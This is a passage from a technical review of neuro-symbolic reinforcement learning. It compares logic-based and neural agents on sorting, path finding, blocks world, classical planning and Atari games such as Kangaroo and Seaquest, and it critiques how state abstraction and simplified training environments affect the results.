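| | 50 | 12%, 42.7 moves | 100%, 4 moves |
| Blocks world | 10 | 0% | 100%, 12 moves |
| | 50 | 0% | 100%, 84 moves |

In sorting, the number of moves is more informative than the success rate because, as Dong and colleagues point out, an agent can sort any list by repeatedly swapping pairs that are in the wrong order. A random list of 50 numbers needs about 45.5 swaps on average even with the best choices, so the NLM's swaps were close to optimal.

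The path experiments showed transfer to larger graphs but did not test longer paths. Dong and colleagues kept the start and target at most five edges apart in training and exactly four edges apart in testing, to limit the number of deduction steps. A 50-node graph therefore did not require a longer chain of reasoning than a 10-node graph.

In the blocks world, the input included which object in each pair was higher and whether the two were in the same column. These facts were enough to determine whether one block was somewhere above another, without reasoning through the blocks between them. If the NLM had received only on(X,Y), covering a column of 50 blocks would have taken six doublings, or 12 layers with a breadth of 3, but it had only seven layers and a breadth of 2.

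The agent also had help during training. It learned from labelled examples to predict whether a move was legal and what effect the move would have, and Dong and colleagues manually joined each block's current and target descriptions. Even so, only 40% of the blocks-world runs passed the final test, which required a perfect score, compared with 60% in path finding and 100% in sorting. The perfect results in the table therefore describe machines that had completed training, not typical runs.

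NLMs also did well on tasks with labelled answers. After training on families of 20 people, they identified relations such as "maternal great uncle" without error in families of 100. But Dong and colleagues trained a separate machine for each task, with depth and breadth chosen to suit it, so these results don't show whether a machine trained on one task could reason about another.

### Extracting a logic program

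Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an NLM's rules are hidden in its weights. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, keep the layers but replace the small networks with operations that can become readable rules. In a Differentiable Logic Machine (DLM), each new predicate combines two inputs, Q and R, by the same product ("and") or probabilistic sum ("or") as in ∂ILP. Each input is a weighted average of the available predicates:

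```
Q = Σ wᵢPᵢ     R = Σ vᵢPᵢ
```

The weights w and the weights v each add up to 1. If w selects "X is not on top" and v selects "there is a Y that X rests on", combining them with "and" gives a predicate that is true for every block with something on it and false for the floor. Like DERRL, a DLM puts its weights on single predicates instead of whole rules, so it needs far fewer weights than a template method.

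A readable program has to select one input in each place instead of averaging several. Zimmer and colleagues compute the inputs' weights with a softmax, but first divide the parameters by a number called the temperature, which they gradually lower. If two inputs have parameters of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but the larger weight rises to 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.1. They also add random noise, so that training doesn't settle on a choice too early, and randomly drop some connections. On their supervised tasks, 95% of runs with all these techniques produced correct readable rules, compared with 58% of runs using a softmax without noise.

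After training, a program keeps only the input with the largest weight in each place and replaces the arithmetic with ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The extracted program then controls the agent, whereas an NLRL agent also uses the low-weight rules that the printout omits.

For the task of putting one block on another, Zimmer and colleagues obtained this policy after simplification:

```
move(X,Y) ← (goal_on(X,Y) or isFloor(Y)), not on(X,Y), top(X)
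```

The policy moves a free block either to the floor or onto its goal block, without checking that the goal block is free. In Jiang and Luo's version of the task, an illegal move changes nothing, so this omission wastes moves but doesn't prevent success. The policy also gives the same value to the winning move and to putting some other block on the floor, and the agent chooses between them at random.

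The next table compares success rates on the three harder tasks, using the best run for each method:

| Task | Objects | NLRL | NLM | DLM, not readable | DLM, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 10 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 50 | out of memory | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Path finding | 10 | out of memory | 100% | 100% | 72.8% |
| | 50 | out of memory | 100% | 100% | 24.4% |
| Blocks world | 10 | out of memory | 100% | 100% | no working program |
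| | 50 | out of memory | 100% | 100% | no working program |

In path finding, readable rules transferred less well than neural ones. On graphs with 50 nodes, the readable program's success rate fell by two thirds, while the neural versions still succeeded every time. A policy written as a program with variables can be applied to more objects, but its rules can still be wrong for them.

Zimmer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a conflict between readability and training on progressively harder problems. If they force the machine to make definite choices on small problems, the rules may not work on larger ones, and by then the weights are hard to change. If they wait until the last lesson, they get a good neural policy that is hard to turn into a program. They partly solve this by extracting a program after each lesson and training a new machine on top of it. This produced the readable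 path-finding policy in the table but failed in the blocks world.

It worked there when the agent copied a teacher instead of learning from reward. The extracted program solved every test problem with 10 and 50 blocks, so a readable solution exists. Finding it required a stack of four machines with eight layers each, which suggests the program is long even after the unused parts are removed.

Extraction also saves memory. For the supervised task of deciding whether a node has exactly two outgoing edges, Dong and colleagues used a breadth of 4. With 50 nodes, a four-place predicate has 5.5 million entries, and the network that combines such predicates takes 16 of them in 24 different orders. At four bytes per number, the inputs to that one network take up about 8.5 GB. An extracted program computes only the predicates it uses and stores them as true-or-false values. This saves memory only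 after training, because a DLM still has to process all the inputs while it learns.

### Planning policies and two-variable logic

Planning research provides the clearest test of what a missing variable does. In classical planning, a program knows what every action does and must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A domain, such as the blocks world, fixes the predicates and actions, and a general policy solves all problems in that domain, with any number of objects.

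Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained graph neural networks for this purpose. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each object and updates it in each layer, using messages from every true fact that mentions the object. For example, on(c,b) sends one message to c and another to b, both computed from the two objects' current vectors. After 30 layers, the network adds up information from all the objects and estimates how many actions remain. The policy takes the action that leads to the lowest estimate. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained the network on correct plan lengths from a planner, without reinforcement learning.

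Ordinary graph networks of this kind can't express more than C₂, which is first-order logic with counting quantifiers but only two variables. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) describes two measures of a formula's complexity. Depth is the maximum nesting of quantifiers, and counting rank is the largest number in a counting quantifier. For example, "There is a node with at least five neighbours" has a depth of 2 and a counting rank of 5.

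Two variables can go a long way if a formula reuses them. Ståhlberg and colleagues define the existence of a path from X to some target like this:

```
P₀(X) = target(X)
Pₖ(X) = there is a Y such that edge(X,Y) and Pₖ₋₁(Y)
```

The formula can reuse X for the next node when expanding Pₖ₋₁(Y), because the expansion doesn't refer to the previous node. Two variables are therefore enough to express a path of any fixed length, although longer paths need deeper nesting. The number of layers limits the network in a similar way, and Ståhlberg and colleagues put the longest path it can find at twice that number, or 60 edges.

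The network solved all 306 test problems, 300 of them with the shortest possible plan. The problems came from 11 planning tasks, and each had more objects than the training problems or was close in size to the largest of them. In Visitall, where a robot has to reach a given place, the network trained on problems with up to 102 objects and was tested on problems with up to 326. The six longer plans were all in Rovers, where several vehicles explore a planet and each has its own map of where it can drive.

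Rovers needs a third variable because a formula describing a rover's route from X to Y has to refer to the rover as well as both places. Ståhlberg and colleagues tested this explanation with a simpler domain called Vacuum, in which robots have to clean one spot. The network found the shortest plan in 20 out of 20 problems when all the robots shared one map. When each robot had its own map, it found the shortest plan in 1 out of 20 problems, and in 4 out of 20 in a version with at most five robots. The task was the same in all three versions, so the separate maps are the likely cause.

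The two-variable theory is not an exact guide to this network, however. In a rebuttal, Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn $C_2$ Features for Planning*, presents two problems that C₂ can tell apart and the network cannot:

| | Current facts | Goal | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | q(a,a), q(b,b) | q(a,b), q(b,a) | 2 |
| Problem 2 | q(a,b), q(b,a) | q(a,b), q(b,a) | 0 |

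A two-variable formula can check whether some goal fact is still missing. But in both problems, each object appears once as the first argument of a current fact and once as the second, and the same is true of the goal facts. If a and b start with identical vectors, they receive identical messages in every layer, and the network gives both problems the same estimate.

Chen confirmed this by trying 100,000 random sets of weights, which never produced estimates more than 1% apart. When he trained the network on just these two problems, its average error never fell below 1, which is what it gets by answering "one action" for both. According to Ståhlberg and colleagues, the 2021 network filled half of each starting vector with random numbers, so the argument might not apply to it. Chen recommends an older design in which all the facts about a pair of objects belong to the same connection, so the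 network can check directly whether a current fact matches a goal fact.

### Adding a third variable

Giving a vector to every group of three objects would solve the Rovers problem, but 50 objects form 125,000 such groups. Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024) instead use vectors for pairs, of which there are 2,500. They also add special facts that link the pairs (X,Z) and (Z,Y) to the pair (X,Y). To limit the number of messages, their basic version adds a link only if X and Z occur together in some fact, and Z and Y do too.

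The test problems were larger than those in training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the average plan length for the solved ones:

| Domain | Original network | With pairs and links |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 50%, 51 actions | 100%, 52 actions |
| Grid | 45%, 12 actions | 75%, 13 actions |
| Rovers | 45%, 288 actions | 70%, 118 actions |
| Vacuum | 100%, 215 actions | 100%, 9 actions |
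| Visitall with coordinates | 25%, 178 actions | 100%, 91 actions |
| Gripper | 100%, 266 actions | 61%, 77 actions |

Success rates alone can mislead. In Vacuum, the original network solved every problem, but its plans were more than 20 times as long. Ståhlberg and colleagues say it reached the goal by accident, since the policy avoids states it has already visited and can continue for 1,000 steps. Gripper, a domain about moving balls between rooms, needs only two variables, and the extra messages made the results worse there. The researchers think the messages slowed training so much that it may not have finished.

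The number of variables a task needs also depends on the state encoder. In a grid with obstacles, an encoder can treat every cell as an object, and two variables are enough to find a path. If it treats the rows and columns as objects instead, an 8 × 4 grid has 12 objects rather than 32, but a step from one cell to the next involves three of them, such as one row and two columns. With this encoding, the original network solved 59.7% of the test problems, and the version with pairs and links solved all of them.

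Another solution is to add the missing concept to the input. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) reports that graph networks can solve domains beyond C₂ once the state includes suitable derived facts, such as a combination of two relations. With a fact like opens(key1,lock3), the network would not have to consider a key, a lock and a shape together. But someone has to know in advance which relations to combine.

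Learning from reward does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) uses graph networks as policies and attributes the remaining failures to the networks' limited expressiveness and to the fact that in some domains no general policy can always find the shortest plan. In the blocks world, for example, putting every block on the table and rebuilding the columns always works, but it often takes unnecessary moves. According to *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024), insufficient expressiveness can make it impossible to learn any general policy in certain domains, because relevantly different states cannot be distinguished.

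Planning researchers are careful about what kind of generalisation they claim. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) calls graph networks a standard choice because they can process states with any number of facts, but as the title indicates, each policy is for one domain. Ståhlberg and colleagues' network has a separate set of weights for each predicate and none for predicates from a new domain, so it would have to be retrained to handle them.

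### Language models trained with automatic checking

A language model takes ordinary text as input, so it can process problems with unfamiliar predicates and at least attempt new kinds of logical problem without a new encoder or new weights. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train such models to reason, on problems whose answers a program can check.

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the general procedure, which isn't specific to logic. In each round, the model receives a question and writes several solutions. A program called a verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, sometimes with an extra reward for the right format. A policy-gradient method then updates the model.

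If the verifier checks only the final answer, the reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. On a true-or-false question, a guess is right half the time, and an argument with two errors that cancel out earns as much as a valid proof. Two papers from 2026 address this problem. One of them, *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, trains models with rewards from formal verification and uses another language model to cross-check the solver's judgments.

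*VeriLogic* (2026) uses Lean 4, a formal language with a program that checks every step of a proof. The system turns a model's reasoning into explicit paths that Lean can check. Training combines a reward for the complete response with feedback on individual paths. When a proof fails, the model receives Lean's error messages and tries to repair the proof. *VeriLogic* reports consistent gains in accuracy on six logical reasoning benchmarks with three base models.

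Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that these premises match the original text. Suppose a problem states that only red keys open a door, and the translation states that all red keys open it. Lean would accept a proof that a particular red key opens the door, although the text doesn't imply it. This is a concern for *VeriLogic*, which used AI tools to translate its problems into Lean. Its checks filtered out faulty formalizations, but a translation can be valid Lean and still misstate the problem.

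An average gain on six benchmarks is also hard to interpret as transfer. To show that a model can reason about more objects, researchers would have to train it on small problems and test it on larger ones with the same rules. To show that it can handle new kinds of problem, they would have to test it on rules and relations unlike those in training. The second experiment is harder to set up with a language model because its pretraining text may have included similar problems.

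Even with a proof checker, the trained policy is still a neural network, and it could settle on an answer first and then write a valid proof for it. Its written reasoning may therefore not be what determined the answer, and deleting a sentence from that reasoning may leave the answer unchanged. An agent that runs an extracted logic program computes its action from the rules themselves, so an action loses its support if a rule it depends on is deleted.

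## What is lost when the environment is simplified

If two situations call for different actions but yield the same facts, no rule search or chain of deduction can tell them apart.

### When merging states does no harm

Formally, as in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, a state encoder maps each state to a set of ground atoms. *SCALAR* (2026), a paper on agents that learn skills with help from a language model, gives an example of the output for a crafting task:

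```
{ has(wood,5), placed(table), ... }
```

A map from states to logical facts gives many different states the same facts. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies such maps in general, whether or not their output is logical. Suppose that states with the same facts also have the same optimal action values, meaning that each action leads to the same return in all of them if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The best policy over the facts is then also the best policy over the original states.

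This condition is stricter than a policy needs. A policy can treat two states alike without loss as long as the same action is best in both. For example, the best first move in taking apart a column is the same for four blocks as for seven, although the move's value differs.

Merging does harm when the best actions differ. Take a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which the player climbs ladders from platform to platform to reach a child at the top. Ladder a is at the right end of the lower platform, and ladder b is at the left end of the upper one. The player is in the middle of one of the platforms, and the encoder reports only horizontal positions:

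| | Player on the lower platform | Player on the upper platform |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | left_of(player,a), right_of(player,b) | left_of(player,a), right_of(player,b) |
| Best action | right, to ladder a | left, to ladder b |

Suppose the two states are equally frequent, and the agent earns 1 for the best action and 0 for any other. A policy over these facts must go right with the same probability p in both states. If it goes left the rest of the time, its average reward is

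```
½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½
```

whatever p is, and any other action lowers the average. An agent that could tell the platforms apart would earn 1. More training cannot close this gap, but one more predicate can:

```
right ← left_of(player,L), same_platform(player,L)
left  ← right_of(player,L), same_platform(player,L)
```

On the lower platform, only ladder a satisfies same_platform, so only the first rule applies. On the upper platform, only ladder b satisfies it, so the agent goes left. Memory would also work, since an agent that remembers climbing ladder a knows which platform it is on.

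### How much a small error can cost

In a game with moving objects, two states almost never have exactly the same action values. Abel and colleagues therefore ask what happens if the values are merely close. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, and merge states only if the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε. The best policy for the merged task then loses at most this much return in the original task, from any starting state:

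```
loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²
```

The proof first shows that merging distorts the value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). One action can look better than it is while another looks worse, so the agent may choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It can repeat this mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

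The bound quickly becomes useless as γ approaches 1:

| ε | γ | Bound on the loss | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 2 | 100 |

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a common discount factor for Atari agents, the upper bound on the agent's loss is 200, but the most it could possibly lose is 100. At this γ, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005.

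Designers also can't easily check the condition, because this requires the optimal action values, and an agent that already had those would not need to learn. Abel and colleagues give a second bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which are easier to estimate. But this bound grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)³. For 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00000005.

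These are worst cases. In experiments on several simulated tasks, Abel and colleagues could shrink the tasks with only a limited loss of performance. A logic policy with approximate facts may therefore still play well, but nearly correct facts do not guarantee a nearly optimal policy. The only way to find out how well the policy performs is to run the agent in the full environment.

### What the facts usually leave out

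Simplified descriptions of an environment often leave out movement. In *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis on Kangaroo and the submarine game Seaquest, Rößler (2025) describes each object with four numbers, which give its presence, its two coordinates, and either its orientation or a value such as the oxygen level. His spatial predicates depend only on the offset between two objects, so a missile 20 pixels away has the same degree of closeness whether it is about to hit the player or has just flown past. Rößler notes that a good close_by_missile predicate would have to account for the missile's trajectory, speed and size, as well as how the player can defend itself. The neural network in the same agent receives the last four frames, from which it can infer the missile's direction.

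Precise timing and control are hard to write as rules. The Kangaroo player can climb only when it overlaps with a ladder. The exact region is part of the game's code, and Rößler says people can find it only by trial and error. If the on_ladder predicate becomes true a few pixels too early, the agent presses "up" and nothing happens. Rößler's rules also contain no actions for punching, shooting, jumping or dodging.

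The current observation lacks some information, such as which rooms the agent has visited in the text game with the coin. An encoder that takes only the current observation as input cannot distinguish between histories that lead to the same observation.

Encoders that output a set of facts also discard uncertainty, since each fact is either in the set or not. Degrees of truth keep more information but can be ambiguous. A degree of 0.5 for closeby(player, enemy) may mean that the enemy is at a medium distance, or that the detector is unsure whether there is an enemy. It might be better for the agent to keep walking in the first case and wait for a clearer view in the second.

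Quantities lose detail when a predicate turns them into categories. One Seaquest rule sends the player to the surface if oxygen_low holds. If the threshold is fixed, oxygen_low becomes true at the same oxygen level for a player just below the surface and for one at the bottom, who needs much longer to surface. In *SCALAR*'s example, has(wood,5) keeps the exact amount of wood, but placed(table) omits the distance to the table.

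A rule can refer only to objects that someone has named. In Kangaroo, monkeys throw some coconuts and others fall from above. Rößler's rules include a predicate for thrown coconuts but none for falling ones, and he switched off the falling coconuts in all his experiments.

### The price of more predicates

The obvious remedy for most of these gaps is to add a predicate such as moving_towards(missile, player). An encoder that uses k true-or-false facts can distinguish at most 2ᵏ groups of states, so each new fact can double that number.

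Adding predicates to capture more detail enlarges the rule search. In the earlier count with five two-argument predicates and three variables, a sixth predicate would raise the number of three-atom bodies from 14,190 to 24,804. Finer distinctions also leave the agent with less experience of each group of states. If a new fact splits a group in half, the agent has only half as many examples from which to learn what to do in each part.

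Choosing the predicates is itself a search problem. *ExoPredicator* (2025), a paper on robot planning, has a language model propose predicates written as short Python programs, then looks for the best subset. Twenty proposals have more than a million subsets, and scoring each one takes a lot of computation because the system has to learn how the world behaves in terms of those predicates. *ExoPredicator* therefore starts with no predicates and adds one at a time, which means scoring at most 210 sets for 20 proposals. It also learns the world model once, with all the predicates, and reuses it for every subset. The scoring favours small sets. Like NUDGE's rule search, this search can miss predicates that are useful only in combination.

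A designer can avoid the larger rule search by putting the information inside an existing predicate, as *BlendRL* does with the platform in left_of(player, ladder), but then readers cannot see that information in the rules.

### Learning what "left of" means

GRAIL, the 2026 system by Shindo and colleagues, learns such meanings from experience. It gives the clearest test so far of how well concepts from a simplified environment work in a fuller one, because the same predicate needs a different meaning in each of its three Atari games:

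- In Kangaroo, the player is left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform.
- In Seaquest, the player swims freely and is left of a diver at any depth.
- In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, so "left of" refers to the midpoint between the next two flags, and the player must steer before reaching them.

GRAIL replaces each hand-written spatial predicate with a small neural network. The network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and outputs a degree of truth. It has about 2,300 parameters, compared with two in the simple formula for closeness.

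These networks learn poorly from reward alone. Rößler, who also co-wrote GRAIL, explains why with the rule for going right in Kangaroo, which applies if the player is left of at least one ladder. When going right turns out well, the learner can conclude that the player was left of some ladder, but not which one.

Rößler's system makes this worse by combining the ladders with a very sharp version of the maximum, which sends nearly all the gradient to the ladder that already has the highest value. Suppose an untrained network gives left_of a degree of 0.5 for the ladder on the player's platform and 0.6 for a ladder on another platform. With his settings, the second ladder gets more than 99.99% of the gradient. A good move to the right then trains the network to apply left_of to the wrong ladder.

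To prevent this, GRAIL asks a language model to write a rough version of each predicate as a short program. One such program requires the player to be to the left of the ladder and no more than 8 units above or below it. During training, GRAIL compares the network with this program at 49 × 49 offsets and penalises disagreement:

```
loss = reinforcement-learning loss + (1 − κ · t/T) · c · disagreement
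```

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and c is the strength of the penalty. With κ = 1, the penalty falls to zero by the end of training, so the language model's version guides the network early and reward has more influence later.

### Results without enemies

GRAIL's first training stage runs for 10 million steps in simplified environments. Shindo and colleagues remove all the enemies, turn off the agent's neural policy, keep the rule weights fixed, and reward only the main goal of the game. One reason is that the rules have no actions for fighting or dodging. Another reason is that the agent can't tell which rules are useful until it knows what their predicates mean, but it can learn those meanings only through the rules.

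The table shows the average return and standard deviation in the simplified games. Skiing scores are negative, and values closer to zero are better. The two language models are GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | |
| GPT-4o, unrefined | 1112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5171 ± 124 |
| Claude, unrefined | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5388 ± 60 |
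| Reward alone | 1280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5086 ± 128 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5253 ± 95 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5021 ± 22 |
| None (neural agent) | 1045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 | −5492 ± 2496 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL performs almost as well as the experts' concepts and earns more than three times the return of the language models' unrefined ones. The language models' concepts were roughly right but had the wrong dimensions. GPT-4o's "left of" was too narrow vertically, and Claude's stopped too close to the ladder. GRAIL's networks corrected both errors, and their performance rose as their concepts diverged from the language models' versions.

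Guidance from language models made a large difference only in Kangaroo. In Seaquest and Skiing, networks that learned from reward alone did about as well as the best version of GRAIL, and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o. This fits Rößler's explanation, since Kangaroo is the game in which reward can be credited to the wrong platform's ladder.

It is less clear how much the Kangaroo networks had to discover about platforms. In Rößler's thesis, the rules have no separate condition for the platform, so left_of_ladder must learn it. In a journal manuscript by Shindo and colleagues, which gives practically the same returns, the printed rules do have one:

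```
right_ladder ← left_of_ladder(P,L), same_level_ladder(P,L)
```

This version is the repair from the two-platform example. If the agent used it, a wrong value of left_of_ladder for another platform would barely affect the agent's actions, so reward would do little to correct that value.

### Results with enemies

In the second stage, Shindo and colleagues freeze the concepts that the rules use and bring the enemies back. For 60 million steps, they train a new neural policy and a module that decides how much control the rules and the network each have. The agent gets a reward of 20 for completing a level and 1 for any other scoring event. The manuscript gives these averages per episode for the two games with enemies:

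| Agent | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: goals | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural agent | 2589 | 0.65 | 2216 | 0.00 |
| Hybrid with expert concepts | 5925 | 3.48 | 4706 | 0.00 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 8155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In the simplified Kangaroo, GRAIL's agent and the agent with expert concepts both reached the child 2.00 times per episode. With enemies, the agent with expert concepts reaches the child more than four times as often as GRAIL's. Episodes with enemies have no time limit, so the counts aren't directly comparable with those from the simplified game, but this change applied to both agents. Even with its learned concepts, GRAIL's agent does little better than the neural agent, which has no concepts and reaches the child 0.65 times per episode.

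GRAIL with Claude nevertheless has the highest return in Kangaroo, at 8,155 points. In the simplified game, where nothing else earned points, reaching the goal (the child) was worth about 1,800 points. At that rate, goals account for only about 1,400 of GRAIL with Claude's points, and the rest must come from actions like punching monkeys. The agent with expert concepts earns almost all of its return by reaching the child.

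The pattern in Seaquest is the opposite. The agent with the highest return never completes a rescue, while GRAIL completes about one per episode and scores lower than the neural agent. Shindo and colleagues take this as evidence that GRAIL pursues goals that other agents neglect. The comparison supports this, but GRAIL completed more than 20 rescues per episode without enemies, so most of its skill in the simplified game was lost when enemies were present.

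These results do not isolate the cause of the drop. The frozen concepts had worked well without enemies, so other parts of the agent may be responsible. The control module uses its own predicates, such as close_by_enemy, which GRAIL can learn only after the enemies return. According to Shindo and colleagues, the expert version of this predicate has almost the same value in Seaquest wherever the enemy is, so it is little help in deciding when to switch between rules and network. The training reward also changed between the stages. An agent that can score more than 20 other events in the time a rescue takes has little incentive to attempt the rescue.

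Even the second stage used a simplified version of Kangaroo. Rößler reports that in both stages he turned off the falling coconuts, repeated the first level, and started each episode on the middle or upper floor. His returns for the first stage match those in the GRAIL paper, so the paper's experiments probably used the same settings. If so, nobody has yet tested these concepts in the unmodified game.

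### Concepts that are wrong despite good returns

Some learned concepts were wrong even in agents with reasonable returns. Shindo and colleagues show Kangaroo networks in which left_of_ladder holds for a ladder on a different platform, and others in which on_ladder favours the top platform regardless of which ladder it should refer to. They suspect the large reward for reaching the top caused the second error. Such errors usually appeared when the penalty for disagreeing with the language model was too weak.

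As with hand-written predicates, a reader could not find these errors in the rules. The errors are visible in maps of the networks' outputs, which are easy to draw because each network has only two inputs.

GRAIL also learns less than its description as "autonomous" suggests. People or language models supply the list of predicates, the rules, the rules for switching control, and non-spatial predicates such as oxygen_low, while OCAtari supplies the objects. An anonymous reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence, who recommended a major revision, argues that GRAIL calibrates predicates whose identity is already fixed. The agent learns where "left of" should apply in a game, but the rules already determine what it is used for. The reviewer also points out that training without the penalty leaves all the rules in place, so this comparison does not measure how much the language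 models' rules contributed. Randomly swapping the language models' versions of different predicates would be one way to test their influence.

All the averages come from three training runs with 100 test episodes each. That may be enough to establish large gaps, such as 3,625 against 1,112, but not to rank agents with returns of 981 and 874 when one of them has a standard deviation of 162. Shindo and colleagues also tried four penalty strengths and reported the best one, which favours GRAIL slightly. One baseline, Claude's unrefined concepts, scored 103 in Seaquest in Rößler's thesis but 559 in the later paper.

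### Every model simplifies

One defence of simplification is that no agent learns from the world in full detail. GRAIL's neural policy, for instance, receives grey images of 84 × 84 pixels. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues more generally that exact abstraction often requires solving the task first, whereas approximate abstraction can make a task much smaller and still allow near-optimal behaviour. Designers can also choose how similar two states must be before merging them.

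The bounds of Abel and colleagues are a good answer to anyone who objects to simplification as such, but they apply only to encoders that merge states of the same environment. They do not cover removing the enemies, which changes what happens after each action and prevents some states from ever occurring. An agent that trains without monkeys never learns what "left of the ladder" should mean when a monkey stands between it and the ladder.

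Shindo and colleagues defend their two stages as a curriculum, in which a learner masters simple cases before difficult ones. Curricula are common in machine learning, and the Neural Logic Machines that solved block problems with 50 objects trained this way. GRAIL freezes its concepts after the first stage, which stops the agent from distorting them to collect quick rewards but also makes any mistakes in them permanent. An ordinary curriculum lets the learner correct early mistakes when it reaches harder problems, whereas GRAIL's ladder concepts stay fixed after the enemies return. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the agent can adapt, and they propose training everything together as the next step.

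Results from the simplified games support a narrower claim, that an agent can learn a spatial predicate about as well as an expert can write it, given the right rules and no enemies. But these results predicted later performance poorly. Agents with equal scores in the simplified Kangaroo differed by a factor of four in the harder version. A better test of the curriculum would compare frozen concepts with concepts that are still trained after the enemies return, use the same rules, rewards and control module for both, and do the final evaluation on the unmodified game.

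## Sharing control between rules and neural networks

In the full environment the monkeys, sharks and barrels return, and many of the rules described so far have no actions for dealing with them. Researchers therefore combine the rules with neural networks. The two can control the agent together, or the rules can determine which of several networks acts or guide a network while it learns.

### Mixing two policies

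A BlendRL agent runs a neural policy on the screen images and a logic policy on the list of objects. At every step, it mixes the two sets of action probabilities:

```
π(a) = β · π_neural(a) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a)
```

The blending weight β is a number between 0 and 1, the network's share of control. It can come from another network or from a second set of rules. *BlendRL* prints these blending rules for Kangaroo (in simplified notation):

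```
0.78: neural ← closeby(player, monkey)
0.51: neural ← closeby(player, coconut)
0.11: logic  ← nothing_around(player)
```

As with the action rules, GPT-4o wrote them and training adjusted the weights.

Suppose a monkey is close to degree 0.9, there is no coconut, and nothing_around holds to degree 0.1. The network's side gets 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.702 and the rules' side gets 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011. Dividing the first value by the sum of both gives β ≈ 0.98. (A plain softmax, which BlendRL applies to its action values, would give only 0.67, so this detail matters.) With invented action probabilities, the mixture looks like this:

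| Action | Network | Rules | Mixture, β = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| punch | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.686 |
| left | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.198 |
| right | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.114 |
| up | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The agent will probably punch the monkey, although it has no rule for punching. The network also keeps much of its control when the danger is slight, because 0.11 is much smaller than 0.78. With degrees of 0.1 for the monkey and 0.9 for nothing_around, β would still be 0.44.

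PPO trains the network, the rule weights and the blending weights together. A slight increase in β changes the probability of an action a in proportion to π_neural(a) − π_logic(a). Training therefore raises β in states like this one after a successful punch and lowers it after a successful step to the right.

One side could take over completely during training, for example if the network found an easy source of points early on. BlendRL discourages this with a bonus for the entropy of the blending weight:

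```
H(β) = −β · ln β − (1 − β) · ln(1 − β)
```

The entropy is 0.69 when β is 0.5, about 0.10 when β is 0.98, and 0 when one side has all the control. The bonus applies in every state, so it favours an even split even where one side should clearly have control. Its coefficient is only 0.01, which limits the harm.

### How well the mixture plays

The table shows the average scores that *BlendRL* reports for two neural agents, a purely logical one, the mixture and human players:

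| Game | PPO | DQN | NUDGE | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,696 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 2,794 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 253 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

In Seaquest, the PPO agent concentrates on shooting sharks and never refills its oxygen, because it loses reward when it surfaces without a diver. The mixed agent uses its rules to collect divers and surface, and its network to shoot. It relies mostly on the rules early in training. As it survives longer, it faces more enemies and relies more on the network.

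Seaquest allows the cleanest comparison with human players, since *BlendRL* lists no changes to that game. For Kangaroo, it lists the removal of falling coconuts, a repeated first level and random starting positions. For Donkey Kong, it lists a repeated first level and random starting positions. The main scores in these two games may therefore not come from the full environment, which makes their comparison with human players doubtful.

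NUDGE, the purely logical agent, had the same action rules as the mixed agent. The player's ability to punch, shoot or jump over barrels was deliberately left out of the instructions to GPT-4o, so NUDGE had no way to fight. The missing rules don't fully explain its low score in Seaquest, however. In a later comparison by Emunds and colleagues, NUDGE had rules for aiming and shooting and still scored only 47.

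*BlendRL* also tested the trained agents without enemies or barrels. The PPO agent earned nothing in any of the three games, while the mixed agent averaged returns of 187, 113 and 263. Its returns varied widely, with standard deviations of 106 to 124, but it could still pursue the goal. These returns are evidently on a different scale from the scores in the table.

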